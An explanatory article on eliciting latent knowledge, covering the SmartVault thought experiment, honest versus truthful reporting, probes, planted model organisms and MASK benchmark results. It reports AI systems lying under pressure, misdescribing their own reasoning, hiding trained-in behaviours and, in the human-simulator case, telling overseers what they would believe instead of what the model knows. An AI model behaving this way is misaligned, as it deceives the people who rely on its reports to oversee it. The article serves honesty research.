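# Eliciting latent knowledge through language models' self-reports: what would count as honest reporting

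## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and why ask the model itself?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its questioners cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for theoretical AI safety research. They considered a system that accurately predicts the results of its actions but leaves out the one fact that would change a person's mind about those actions.

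"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera picture and laser range measurements to an operator. The shape of what lies ahead is latent for the operator, who receives the same data as the drone but cannot make sense of the laser points. The drone's software may therefore have a much better estimate of the shape and distance.

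### Training a language model, and looking inside one

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and produces a base model with a broad range of information.

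Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. Developers may supply examples of the answers they want. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that they verify are correct.

Most of this training does not directly reward a model for reporting what it has worked out. Pre-training favours the likely continuation of a text, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short account of the problem by the research group EleutherAI, points out that people often write things that are false. Human feedback favours whatever the rater approves of, and a rater who misses an error will approve of it.

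While a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone who runs the model can record the activations, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from them. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe for truth built by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model, recorded the activations at each layer, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart using a weighted sum of the activations. With some preparatory processing, the classifier sorted unambiguous truths from falsehoods in a test set with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12.

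Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model sometimes works out the right answer but gives a wrong one. The information may be present halfway through the model's computation and never reach the output. ELK rests on the hope that models hold such information, but a probe alone is weaker evidence of this than it looks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier truth probes failed on sentences as simple as negations, which suggests that they had learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

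### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a hypothetical security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has a camera and more actuators than anyone knows how to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the camera's recording so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show next. People judge such videos, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

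But this search selects for good-looking videos. A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that swaps it for a fake can produce the same video and so receive the same judgment. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

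But the predictor predicts the video correctly even when someone has tampered with the camera, so its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere. The proposal is to add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. People train the reporter on simple scenes, where a weak AI is in control and they can be sure what happened. They hope it will also answer correctly about scenes they can't understand.

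To work out concretely what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net has coarser categories, in which the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks up the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's net and picks the human category that covers them, so it reports what the model itself takes to be true. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

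Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal, and then carries the diamond off. The predictor's variables place the diamond in the robber's pack, but its predicted video shows the diamond on the pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator answers no. The human simulator answers yes, because a person watching the predicted video would suspect nothing.

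| Scene | Where the diamond is | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the room | It is in the room | Yes | Yes |
| Fake screen, which rips before the video ends | Gone | It is gone | No | No |
| Fake screen, which holds | Gone | It is in the room | No | Yes |

Clumsy tampering does not distinguish the two reporters, because the human simulator also reports a theft whenever a viewer would notice one. They differ only in the last row, and people cannot label scenes of that kind. Both reporters give the same answers on the training scenes and get the same score, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher than the honest reporter.

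Christiano and colleagues then tried richer training data and penalties on reporters that are complicated or slow, but for each remedy they found a conceivable case where it fails. They require a method to work in every plausible world, however unlikely, so these cases do not show that real training usually produces human simulators. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a method meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system.

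The same split can arise in a language model. Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained to say whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels, which are all correct. The model may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to predict the engineer's verdict. These would give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. They rename the second outcome an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to current language models, whose outputs fit what an evaluator can observe while their activations may track something else.

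### Asking about the diamond, asking about the answer

Nobody has to build a reporter for a language model, because the model already answers questions. According to EleutherAI, some variation on asking the model what it thinks is the most common approach to finding out what a network has encoded. Asking also takes much less effort than tracing the model's computation. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic followed the computation inside their model Claude 3.5 Haiku step by step. They estimated that this took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

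Asking a model directly sometimes works. *AuditBench* (2026) trained hidden behaviours into language models, and the models often confessed readily when asked outright. The paper treats this as unrealistic for studying models that might conceal things, and it trained the models further to resist confessing. Success with models that confess readily is therefore little evidence that asking will work on models trained not to.

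We can ask a model about the world ("Is the diamond there?") or about itself ("What made you say so?"). An answer to the second kind of question is a self-report. Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept to questions about the world. Anyone can understand what it means for a diamond to be missing, and the vault's owners can reject a plan once they hear that it would lose the diamond, without any theory of what the AI is "trying" to do.

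A model can answer a question correctly but wrongly describe how it got the answer. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude answers 95. When asked how it got there, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers found that the model instead used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the two. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. If so, its account of carrying the 1 resembles a human simulator's answer to a question about the model.

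Self-reports can help even though the diamond is what matters, because a truthful account of how a reporter reached its answer would expose the human simulator. In the last row of the table, the human simulator's false "yes" looks the same from outside as a true one, but it depends on how the video looks, while the direct translator's answer depends on where the diamond is. A researcher can also check such an account without knowing where the diamond is. If a reporter attributes its answer to the diamond's position, the researcher can alter the predicted video inside the network and leave the variables for position alone. If the answer then changes, that contradicts the account.

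However, the human simulator can answer the second question in the same way as the first. When asked what made it answer yes, it can give the explanation a person would find convincing, that it followed the diamond and the diamond never moved. Training that rewards explanations people like would encourage this. A good record on self-reports that researchers can check is also limited evidence about the ones they can't. A model might learn to describe its arithmetic correctly because researchers can trace arithmetic, and still give the answers its audience expects about diamonds.

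A model may also be able to write a self-report without any introspection. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with measurements of their behaviour. The descriptions were very stable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 between two halves of the answers, so the models were not answering at random. But each description fitted other models about as well as the one that gave it, so an observer with a general idea of how language models behave could have written much the same thing. There is also some evidence that models do know something about themselves. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in which models could estimate, to a degree, whether their own answers were correct. This self-knowledge is narrow, but it bears directly on reports about the world.

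Even a perfect self-report doesn't guarantee that the model's beliefs are true. A model can accurately describe how it came to believe that the diamond is safe and still be wrong about the diamond.

### What a usable test needs

To measure any of this, a researcher first needs something to record. For the vault, they can simply record a yes, a no or a probability in reply to a fixed question. A self-report has to be specific enough to be wrong, such as "I carried the 1" rather than "I thought about it carefully."

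Judging the recorded answer then requires a standard, which is difficult to set because honesty concerns what the model believes, and that may differ from the facts. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of what a model "knows" and offer informal signs instead. For instance, the fact in question should have observable effects, and the model's computation should contain a feature that reliably correlates with the fact and helps the model do its task well. In the vault example, this feature would track the diamond's position, and the predicted videos would be worse without it.

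A probe is one way to look for such a feature, but a probe trained on human labels has the same problem as the reporter. Wherever people label correctly, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" get the same label, so the probe may learn to detect either.

Researchers can also get a standard by planting the behaviour to be found. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe model organisms as language models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to show specific behaviours. One of their models leans towards a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Because the researchers put the bias there, they can score any method for uncovering it, including asking the model.

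Planting a hidden rule in a model can damage its ability to explain itself. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. Measured against the original model, these scored 85.7% on general conversation and 46.7% on how natural their written reasoning looked. Training on single-word yes-or-no answers had left one of them unable to produce any explanation for its decision, which an experimenter could easily mistake for concealment. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the same reading method gave very different results on models with equally strong planted quirks, depending on how their makers had trained them.

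Another problem is that a model trained to produce a false sentence on cue may not believe anything the sentence contradicts. In that case the model isn't lying, and a lie detector has nothing to detect. *"Did you lie?"* (2026) surveyed the trained, openly available model organisms in recent work on lie detection and judged that none came with good enough evidence of belief to test the most ambitious lie detectors.

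Finally, an average score over all questions is not enough. Suppose a test has 1,000 vault scenes, 10 of which contain tampering that no viewer would notice. A human simulator gets 99% on the whole test but zero on those 10. Only those 10 distinguish it from an honest reporter, so they need a separate score, and whoever writes the test must have some way of knowing the truth about them that the simulated viewer lacks.

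Christiano and colleagues consider one such method, in which a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then says what really happened. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human knowledge, because that reporter would detect any trick a human operator could devise. It would still miss a theft that exploited a property of transistors unknown to any human, and nobody could write a test question about such a theft.

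## What makes a report honest rather than merely true?

A wrong answer about the diamond is dishonest only if the system that gives it knows better. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguished honesty from truthfulness for AI systems that make statements in ordinary language. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

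An honest system whose beliefs are all true is also truthful. But a true statement can be dishonest. Suppose a system wrongly believes that a robber took the diamond and, to hide the supposed theft, says that the diamond is safe. The statement happens to be true, but it is dishonest because the system believes it is false.

Both definitions restrict only what a system states, so a system that states nothing satisfies both. Evans and colleagues therefore also want the system to state the truth when asked. A test has to count refusals for the same reason.

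Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI developers, partly because people can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also see a loophole in a rule that demands only honesty. When a falsehood is useful, a system can obey the rule by coming to believe it, which they call strategic delusion. But in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the questioner often doesn't know the answer, so they can't check the statement against the world and must instead ask whether the system says what it believes.

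Deception is different again, because it depends on the listener. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines it formally. According to the restatement in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally influences the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. In this account, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false.

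Their example is a game in which a defender, who is strong nine times out of ten, either defends or retreats. An attacker who cannot see the defender's strength then decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for making the move that suits its strength. Retreating suits a weak defender, but the attacker attacks anyone who retreats, so a weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending. It therefore defends, and the attacker takes it for a strong one. The influence is intentional because the weak defender would retreat and collect all 3 points if the attacker were certain not to attack.

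The defender deceives without stating anything, but the human simulator may give a dishonest answer without deceiving anyone in this sense. It reports what a viewer would conclude, whether or not it aims to influence a decision. ELK therefore needs a definition that counts this answer as dishonest without requiring proof of intent.

### The honest answer as a best guess

Friedl and colleagues give such a definition using a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables influence others. Some variables describe the world, one stands for the system's decision (here, its answer), and one stands for the score it receives in training. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the system sees that variable before it answers. In the vault, an arrow runs from the diamond's location to the camera's recording, and another runs from the recording to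 the answer. No arrow runs directly from the location to the answer, because the system never sees the diamond itself.

They use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the system believes it to be. An answer y to a question about the variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

Here o is everything the system observes before answering, and the vertical bar means "given". P_A is probability according to the system's model of the world, and y′ ranges over all possible values of Y. An honest answer therefore names the value the system considers most probable. If two values tie for most probable, either is honest.

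Suppose the system is 70% confident that the diamond is in the room. In the first two rows below, the diamond is actually gone, so the system is confident of something false.

| Where the diamond is | Answer | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | "In the room" | No | Yes |
| Gone | "Gone" | Yes | No |
| In the room | "In the room" | Yes | Yes |
| In the room | "Gone" | No | No |

Moving the diamond without changing the system's observations changes which answers are true but not which are honest. A researcher who knows only where the diamond is therefore cannot tell whether an answer is honest.

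Friedl and colleagues use two football referees, both honest, to show how honest answers can be false. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Nobody in his position could have done better. The other wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. He had the information he needed, but his model of the world was wrong.

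### How much doubt can an honest answer hide?

Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.40 to the diamond being in the room, 0.35 to its being in a robber's pack, and 0.25 to its being out of the country. If the owner asks where the diamond is, the honest answer is "in the room", even though the system gives a probability of 0.60 to its being somewhere else. If the owner asks whether the diamond is in the room, the honest answer is "no", because 0.60 is more than 0.40. Both answers are honest under the definition, but they contradict each other because the two questions divide up the possibilities differently.

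Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the question is one of several. A question about an uncertain variable might ask for the system's best guess, a value it outright believes, its probabilities, or an average where averaging makes sense. They chose the best guess because they find it conceptually clearer and because language models mostly make plain assertions. If the question asks for probabilities, the honest answer is the whole list of them, and the contradiction disappears. It is therefore better to ask for probabilities in a test wherever a model can state them, and existing scoring rules reward a forecaster for stating its real probabilities.

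*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines honesty in terms of confidence. Before answering a question, the model should state a confidence equal to its accuracy, the probability that an answer it produces will be correct. Accuracy is easier to measure than belief, but it is a different property. Suppose the model with the 0.40 credence answers "in the room" every time, and the diamond is gone. Its accuracy on that question is zero, so it should have stated zero, and a sincere report of 40% counts as an error. The definition is a standard of truthfulness about one's own reliability, and like any standard of truthfulness, it requires someone to know the right answer.

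Well-calibrated confidence scores are also of little use to a listener who never sees them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) points out that a model's scores can match its accuracy perfectly while all its sentences sound equally certain. Training on human ratings encourages this uniform certainty, because raters prefer fluent, assertive answers to hedged ones.

How much doubt a speaker must mention may depend on what the listener has at stake. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) imagine Norma, a careful person who has read the weather report and believes that it won't rain. Bob, who is planning a hike that would be dangerous in rain, asks her about the weather. Norma knows that a few of her beliefs are wrong, though not which ones, and that Bob would not risk the hike on evidence like hers. The paper's position is that she would not be fully honest if she simply told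 him "it won't rain", even though she believes it. The same sentence would be fine if Bob only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk.

### Omissions and misleading truths

Friedl and Ward, who helped propose the best-guess definition, also argue that saying what one believes is not enough for honesty. In one of their examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him last night. Mary believes what she says, so she is honest in Evans and colleagues' sense. But if she said it to influence what John does next, and he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him in Ward's sense.

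Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an honest act as one that gives the other person objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate in what they are doing together. For conversation, they borrow the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of cooperation, in which a speaker should say enough for the purpose at hand, say only what she believes and has evidence for, stay relevant and be clear. If Mary tells John something true but leaves out what he asked for, she has not said enough. On this account, honesty comes in degrees, and someone who misleads with a true statement is less dishonest than someone who lies.

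The vault's owner could be misled in the same way. If the system believes that the robber came through the roof, Evans and colleagues would count "no" as an honest reply to "Has anyone opened the door tonight?" Their notion of broad truthfulness includes avoiding misleading truths, but they consider it too vague to serve as a standard.

Existing tests mostly miss such answers. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) for deceptive output from language models. All 50 tested for fabrication, nine tested for omission, and only three touched on true statements that mislead. Scoring an omission requires someone to decide what the model should have said, and scoring a misleading truth requires someone to judge what the listener would infer.

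ELK avoids part of this difficulty because the questioner can set both the question and the possible answers. Mary could not have evaded a question that required a yes or no. Evans and colleagues also suggest follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the previous statement misleading. But an owner who asks only about the door may still miss a theft through the roof. Shi and colleagues propose pairing each factual test with one that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts.

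Combining all this into a single measure of honesty would be hard because graders would have to agree on the purpose of each conversation and what the listener has at stake. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say that the social roles of AI systems are too poorly specified to settle which norms of honesty apply. Scoring omissions separately would at least keep disagreements about what a model should have volunteered from affecting the score for what it asserted.

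Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also claim that their broader definition removes the loophole of strategic delusion. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the Earth is flat, so that he can pass a flat-Earth society's lie detector. What he tells the society is sincere, but it is part of a plan to deceive that an honest agent would never have begun. This argument works when the speaker arranged the delusion, but Evans and colleagues also worry about delusions that the developer or the training process produced. In those cases the system has no dishonest plan, so it would be dishonest on the broader definition only if it could tell that its evidence was poor or that the listener wouldn't rely on it.

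### When honest answers are also true

For some systems the choice between honesty and truthfulness makes no difference. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the honest policies for answering questions about Y are exactly the truthful ones. A policy here is a rule that determines which answer the system gives to which observations. The main conditions are:

- **Enough information.** Whatever the system observes must settle the answer, so that one value of Y has probability 1 in the true model of the world. The linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet this condition.
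- **Enough capability.** The system's expected score must come within some small distance of the best possible score, and must do so under a wide range of changes to the environment.
- **A suitable environment.** The best policy must depend on what the world is like, and the system's answer must affect its score directly, without first changing the world in a way that affects the score. The result holds for almost all environments of this kind, though not for every one.

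The proof builds on a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that a system can do nearly as well as possible under so many changes only if its causal model of the world is nearly correct. Let δ be the largest amount by which the system's expected score falls short of the best possible score. The probabilities in its model then differ from the true ones by at most cδ, where c is a constant for that environment. The true value of Y has probability 1, so the system gives it a probability of at least 1 − cδ and gives every other value at most cδ. If cδ is below one half, the system's best guess is the true value, so its honest answer is also true.

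The theorem doesn't cover a system, however capable, whose observations leave real doubt, but rewarding true answers can still encourage such a system to be honest. If a true answer earns 1 point and a false one earns nothing, the system that is 70% confident expects 0.7 points for saying "in the room" and 0.3 for saying "gone". Scoring answers this way requires someone who can mark them correctly, and Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorems concern what may happen on questions where nobody can.

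### When the model has no such concept

The definition and the theorem both assume that the system's model contains the variable in the question. If the model has no variable Y, P_A(Y = y | o) is undefined and we cannot use the inequality to identify an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues leave this case for future work. Christiano and colleagues discuss it at length as ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. An AI might reason about atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict the course of a society without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about models whose computation doesn't divide into anything a person would recognise as a concept.

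In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables. In each agent's model, someone who knows the hidden variable must learn nothing more about one part of the observations from the other part. They prove that Alice can always recover her variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if each part of the observations alone determines hers.

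The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition. It can be worked out from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. The condition is necessary because Bob might use either part as his hidden variable, and Alice must then be able to work out her variable from that part alone. The result holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

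The guarantee is weakest in the cases ELK is meant to handle. Suppose the two parts are the two halves of the night's recording, and the owner's concept is whether the diamond stays in the room all night. If a robber puts up a perfect fake screen halfway through, neither half of the recording reveals the theft, so the condition fails. The AI may also predict the recording much better than the owner does, which breaks the assumption that both assign the same probabilities. A translation may still exist, since a particular AI may well keep track of where the diamond is, but no theorem of this kind guarantees it.

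Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even if it has no concept of a lasting object, because in the person's model "the same chair" explains why the chair looks as it did before. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The right answer depends on why the chair looks the same, and the AI can know this without having the person's concept of a chair.

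In a harder case, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while an AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether miasma was present. If a virus made them ill, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say yes, because something real produces the pattern that these people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. Yet answering "yes" leaves the listeners with a false theory of disease, and a speaker who was cooperative in Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' sense would presumably tell them about viruses.

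Christiano and colleagues do not think a solution to ELK has to settle such cases. They require only that the AI never gives an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer is better. By that test, "nothing has happened to it" fails for the swapped chair, while the question about miasma is too unclear for either answer to count against the AI.

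## When does a language model believe something definite enough to report?

To judge whether an answer is honest, a researcher has to find out what the system believes without relying on that answer. With people, the researcher can use money to encourage honest reports. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a standard scheme that pays a forecaster 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, where x is the probability the forecaster announced. Someone who believes the claim has probability p expects to earn the most by announcing x = p. But a language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

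### Is there a belief to find?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a network trained to predict text may keep track of which statements are true if that improves its predictions. They are replying to some sceptics who say that a language model doesn't know anything because all it does is predict the next token. In their view, this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things in the process. Experiments are needed to find out whether any network tracks truth too, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

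Another objection is that only something with a mind can have beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids this objection by suggesting that we attribute beliefs and goals to AI systems in a weaker sense that doesn't require a mind. In his example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, whether or not it has a mind. This weaker sense is enough for ELK, since the best-guess definition of honesty requires only that the system assign probabilities to answers, not that it be conscious of them.

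Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the diamond is gone". An AI might believe it, want it to be true, suppose it for the sake of argument, or give it some probability. Many current tools find only concepts. If a researcher found that the concepts "diamond" and "gone" were active in the vault's AI, they still wouldn't know whether the AI believed that the diamond was gone or was trying to get rid of it. Chalmers wants a "thought log" that would record both the proposition and the AI's attitude to it. For a chess program, one line might record the goal of winning, and another the judgment that a certain queen move will win, with probability 0.8.

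No existing method produces such a log. A complete one may be impossible, because anyone who believes that the diamond is gone arguably also believes that "the diamond is gone or the moon is made of cheese", along with endless similar statements. Chalmers therefore distinguishes stored beliefs from active judgments. A sleeping person still has the stored belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, stored beliefs would be in the weights and active judgments in the activations.

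Chalmers also discusses the objection that models are too unreliable to have beliefs. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. He compares a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question to people in a state the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing." Such people may lack a definite belief but lean one way in some contexts. A model in this state has no single belief for its report to match, so a test of honesty has to leave the question out or accept "I have no settled view" as the honest answer.

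### Four standards for a belief inside the network

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that seems to mark statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether to treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the pattern should mark statements correctly where the model ought to know the answer. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did this for more than 80% of a set of common facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The original test had overstated the probes' accuracy. A bigger test would help, but researchers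 can score accuracy only on settled facts, many of which are also easy to look up online. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting statements that are both true and easy to look up, rather than all true statements.

Coherence can be checked without knowing the right answer. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even should add up to 1. A reading should also give the same result for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" and for the same sentence with its halves swapped. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a pattern with roughly this kind of consistency, but its readings were not robust when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy, because a reading might pass by tracking what most Westerners believe or what is true in some imagined world.

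Uniformity requires the same way of reading the activations to work on every subject. A probe meets this standard if it separates true from false statements about plants as well as it does for cities. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity even within a single subject, because the pattern for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Of the four standards, this one matters most for ELK, because it would justify applying a method that works on scenes people can label to scenes they can't.

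Use requires the model to rely on the pattern when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they mark it as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella, the pattern may carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In a real experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found activations that tracked the pieces. When they altered the activations to turn a black piece white, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

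Whether a system uses a belief is harder to test in the general case, because the belief's effect depends on the system's goal. A system whose goal is to deceive its questioner also does better with true beliefs, but its answers will differ from those of an honest system.

### Asking when nothing is at stake

Outsiders can't apply these standards to a model whose developer keeps the weights private. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a substitute that needs only conversation. They take a model's belief to be what it says when nobody is pushing it to lie. They published 1,000 of the benchmark's 1,500 items and held back the other 500 to check whether developers had fitted their models to the public ones.

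For most items, the tester starts with a question that has a known answer, such as whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. According to *MASK*, Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the benchmark, the tester asks the model about this three times in neutral terms. If the answers to a yes-or-no question agree, the tester also asks two related questions. If those answers are consistent with the earlier ones, the tester counts the model as having a belief on that item, and otherwise as having none.

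In a separate conversation, the model receives a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. Another language model judges which answer, if any, each reply gives. A reply that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and an evasive reply does not. Ren and colleagues avoided obvious fiction. They also avoided prompts that offered new evidence, since those might change the model's belief rather than pressure it to lie. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time.

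They tested 30 models. These four show the range:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Lied at least once in ten tries | Correct when asked neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

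The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score higher while giving fewer honest answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, although Claude gave more than three times as many honest answers. Llama seldom lied, partly because it seldom had a stable belief to contradict.

This also affects the benchmark's best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power are less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of −0.60 with honesty and +0.87 with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues removed the items on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation became weaker. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten tries. The safer conclusion is therefore only that extra computing power doesn't make models more honest.

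Some newer models score far higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But scores do not rise steadily with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an independent researcher's test of seven newer models, found that most still fit the old pattern, while two were much more honest than their computing power would predict.

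On Scale Labs' leaderboard, evasive replies and missing beliefs make up about 25–35% of the results. A model in that range with a score of 95% would have answered honestly on only 60–70% of the items.

Developers also train for honesty and use MASK to measure the result. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that such training reduced lying. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK, and the card for Grok 4.6 lists a test that xAI calls "MASK-Rectified", so scores from different cards may not be comparable. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a 50% limit on lying in its safety framework and then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

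### A model that misreports from the start

MASK measures whether a model contradicts itself when it has a reason to. A model that misreports its belief when asked neutrally, and then sticks to its story, passes. Suppose the vault's AI believes that the diamond is gone:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | MASK result | Was the answer under pressure honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gone" | "Gone" | Honest | Yes |
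| "Gone" | "In the room" | Lie | No |
| "In the room" | "In the room" | Honest | No |
| "In the room" | "Gone" | Lie | Yes |

The third row describes the human simulator, if it still reports the viewer's conclusion under pressure. In the last row, pressure makes the model say what it believes, and MASK counts that answer as a lie.

The repeated and related questions don't expose an AI that simulates a viewer's beliefs. A viewer who believes that the diamond is in the room will also believe that nobody has carried it off, so a good simulation gives consistent answers. MASK also compares the neutral answer with the truth, but it would record the simulator's false answer as a mistake, even if the AI knows the diamond is gone. That comparison also requires someone to know where the diamond is.

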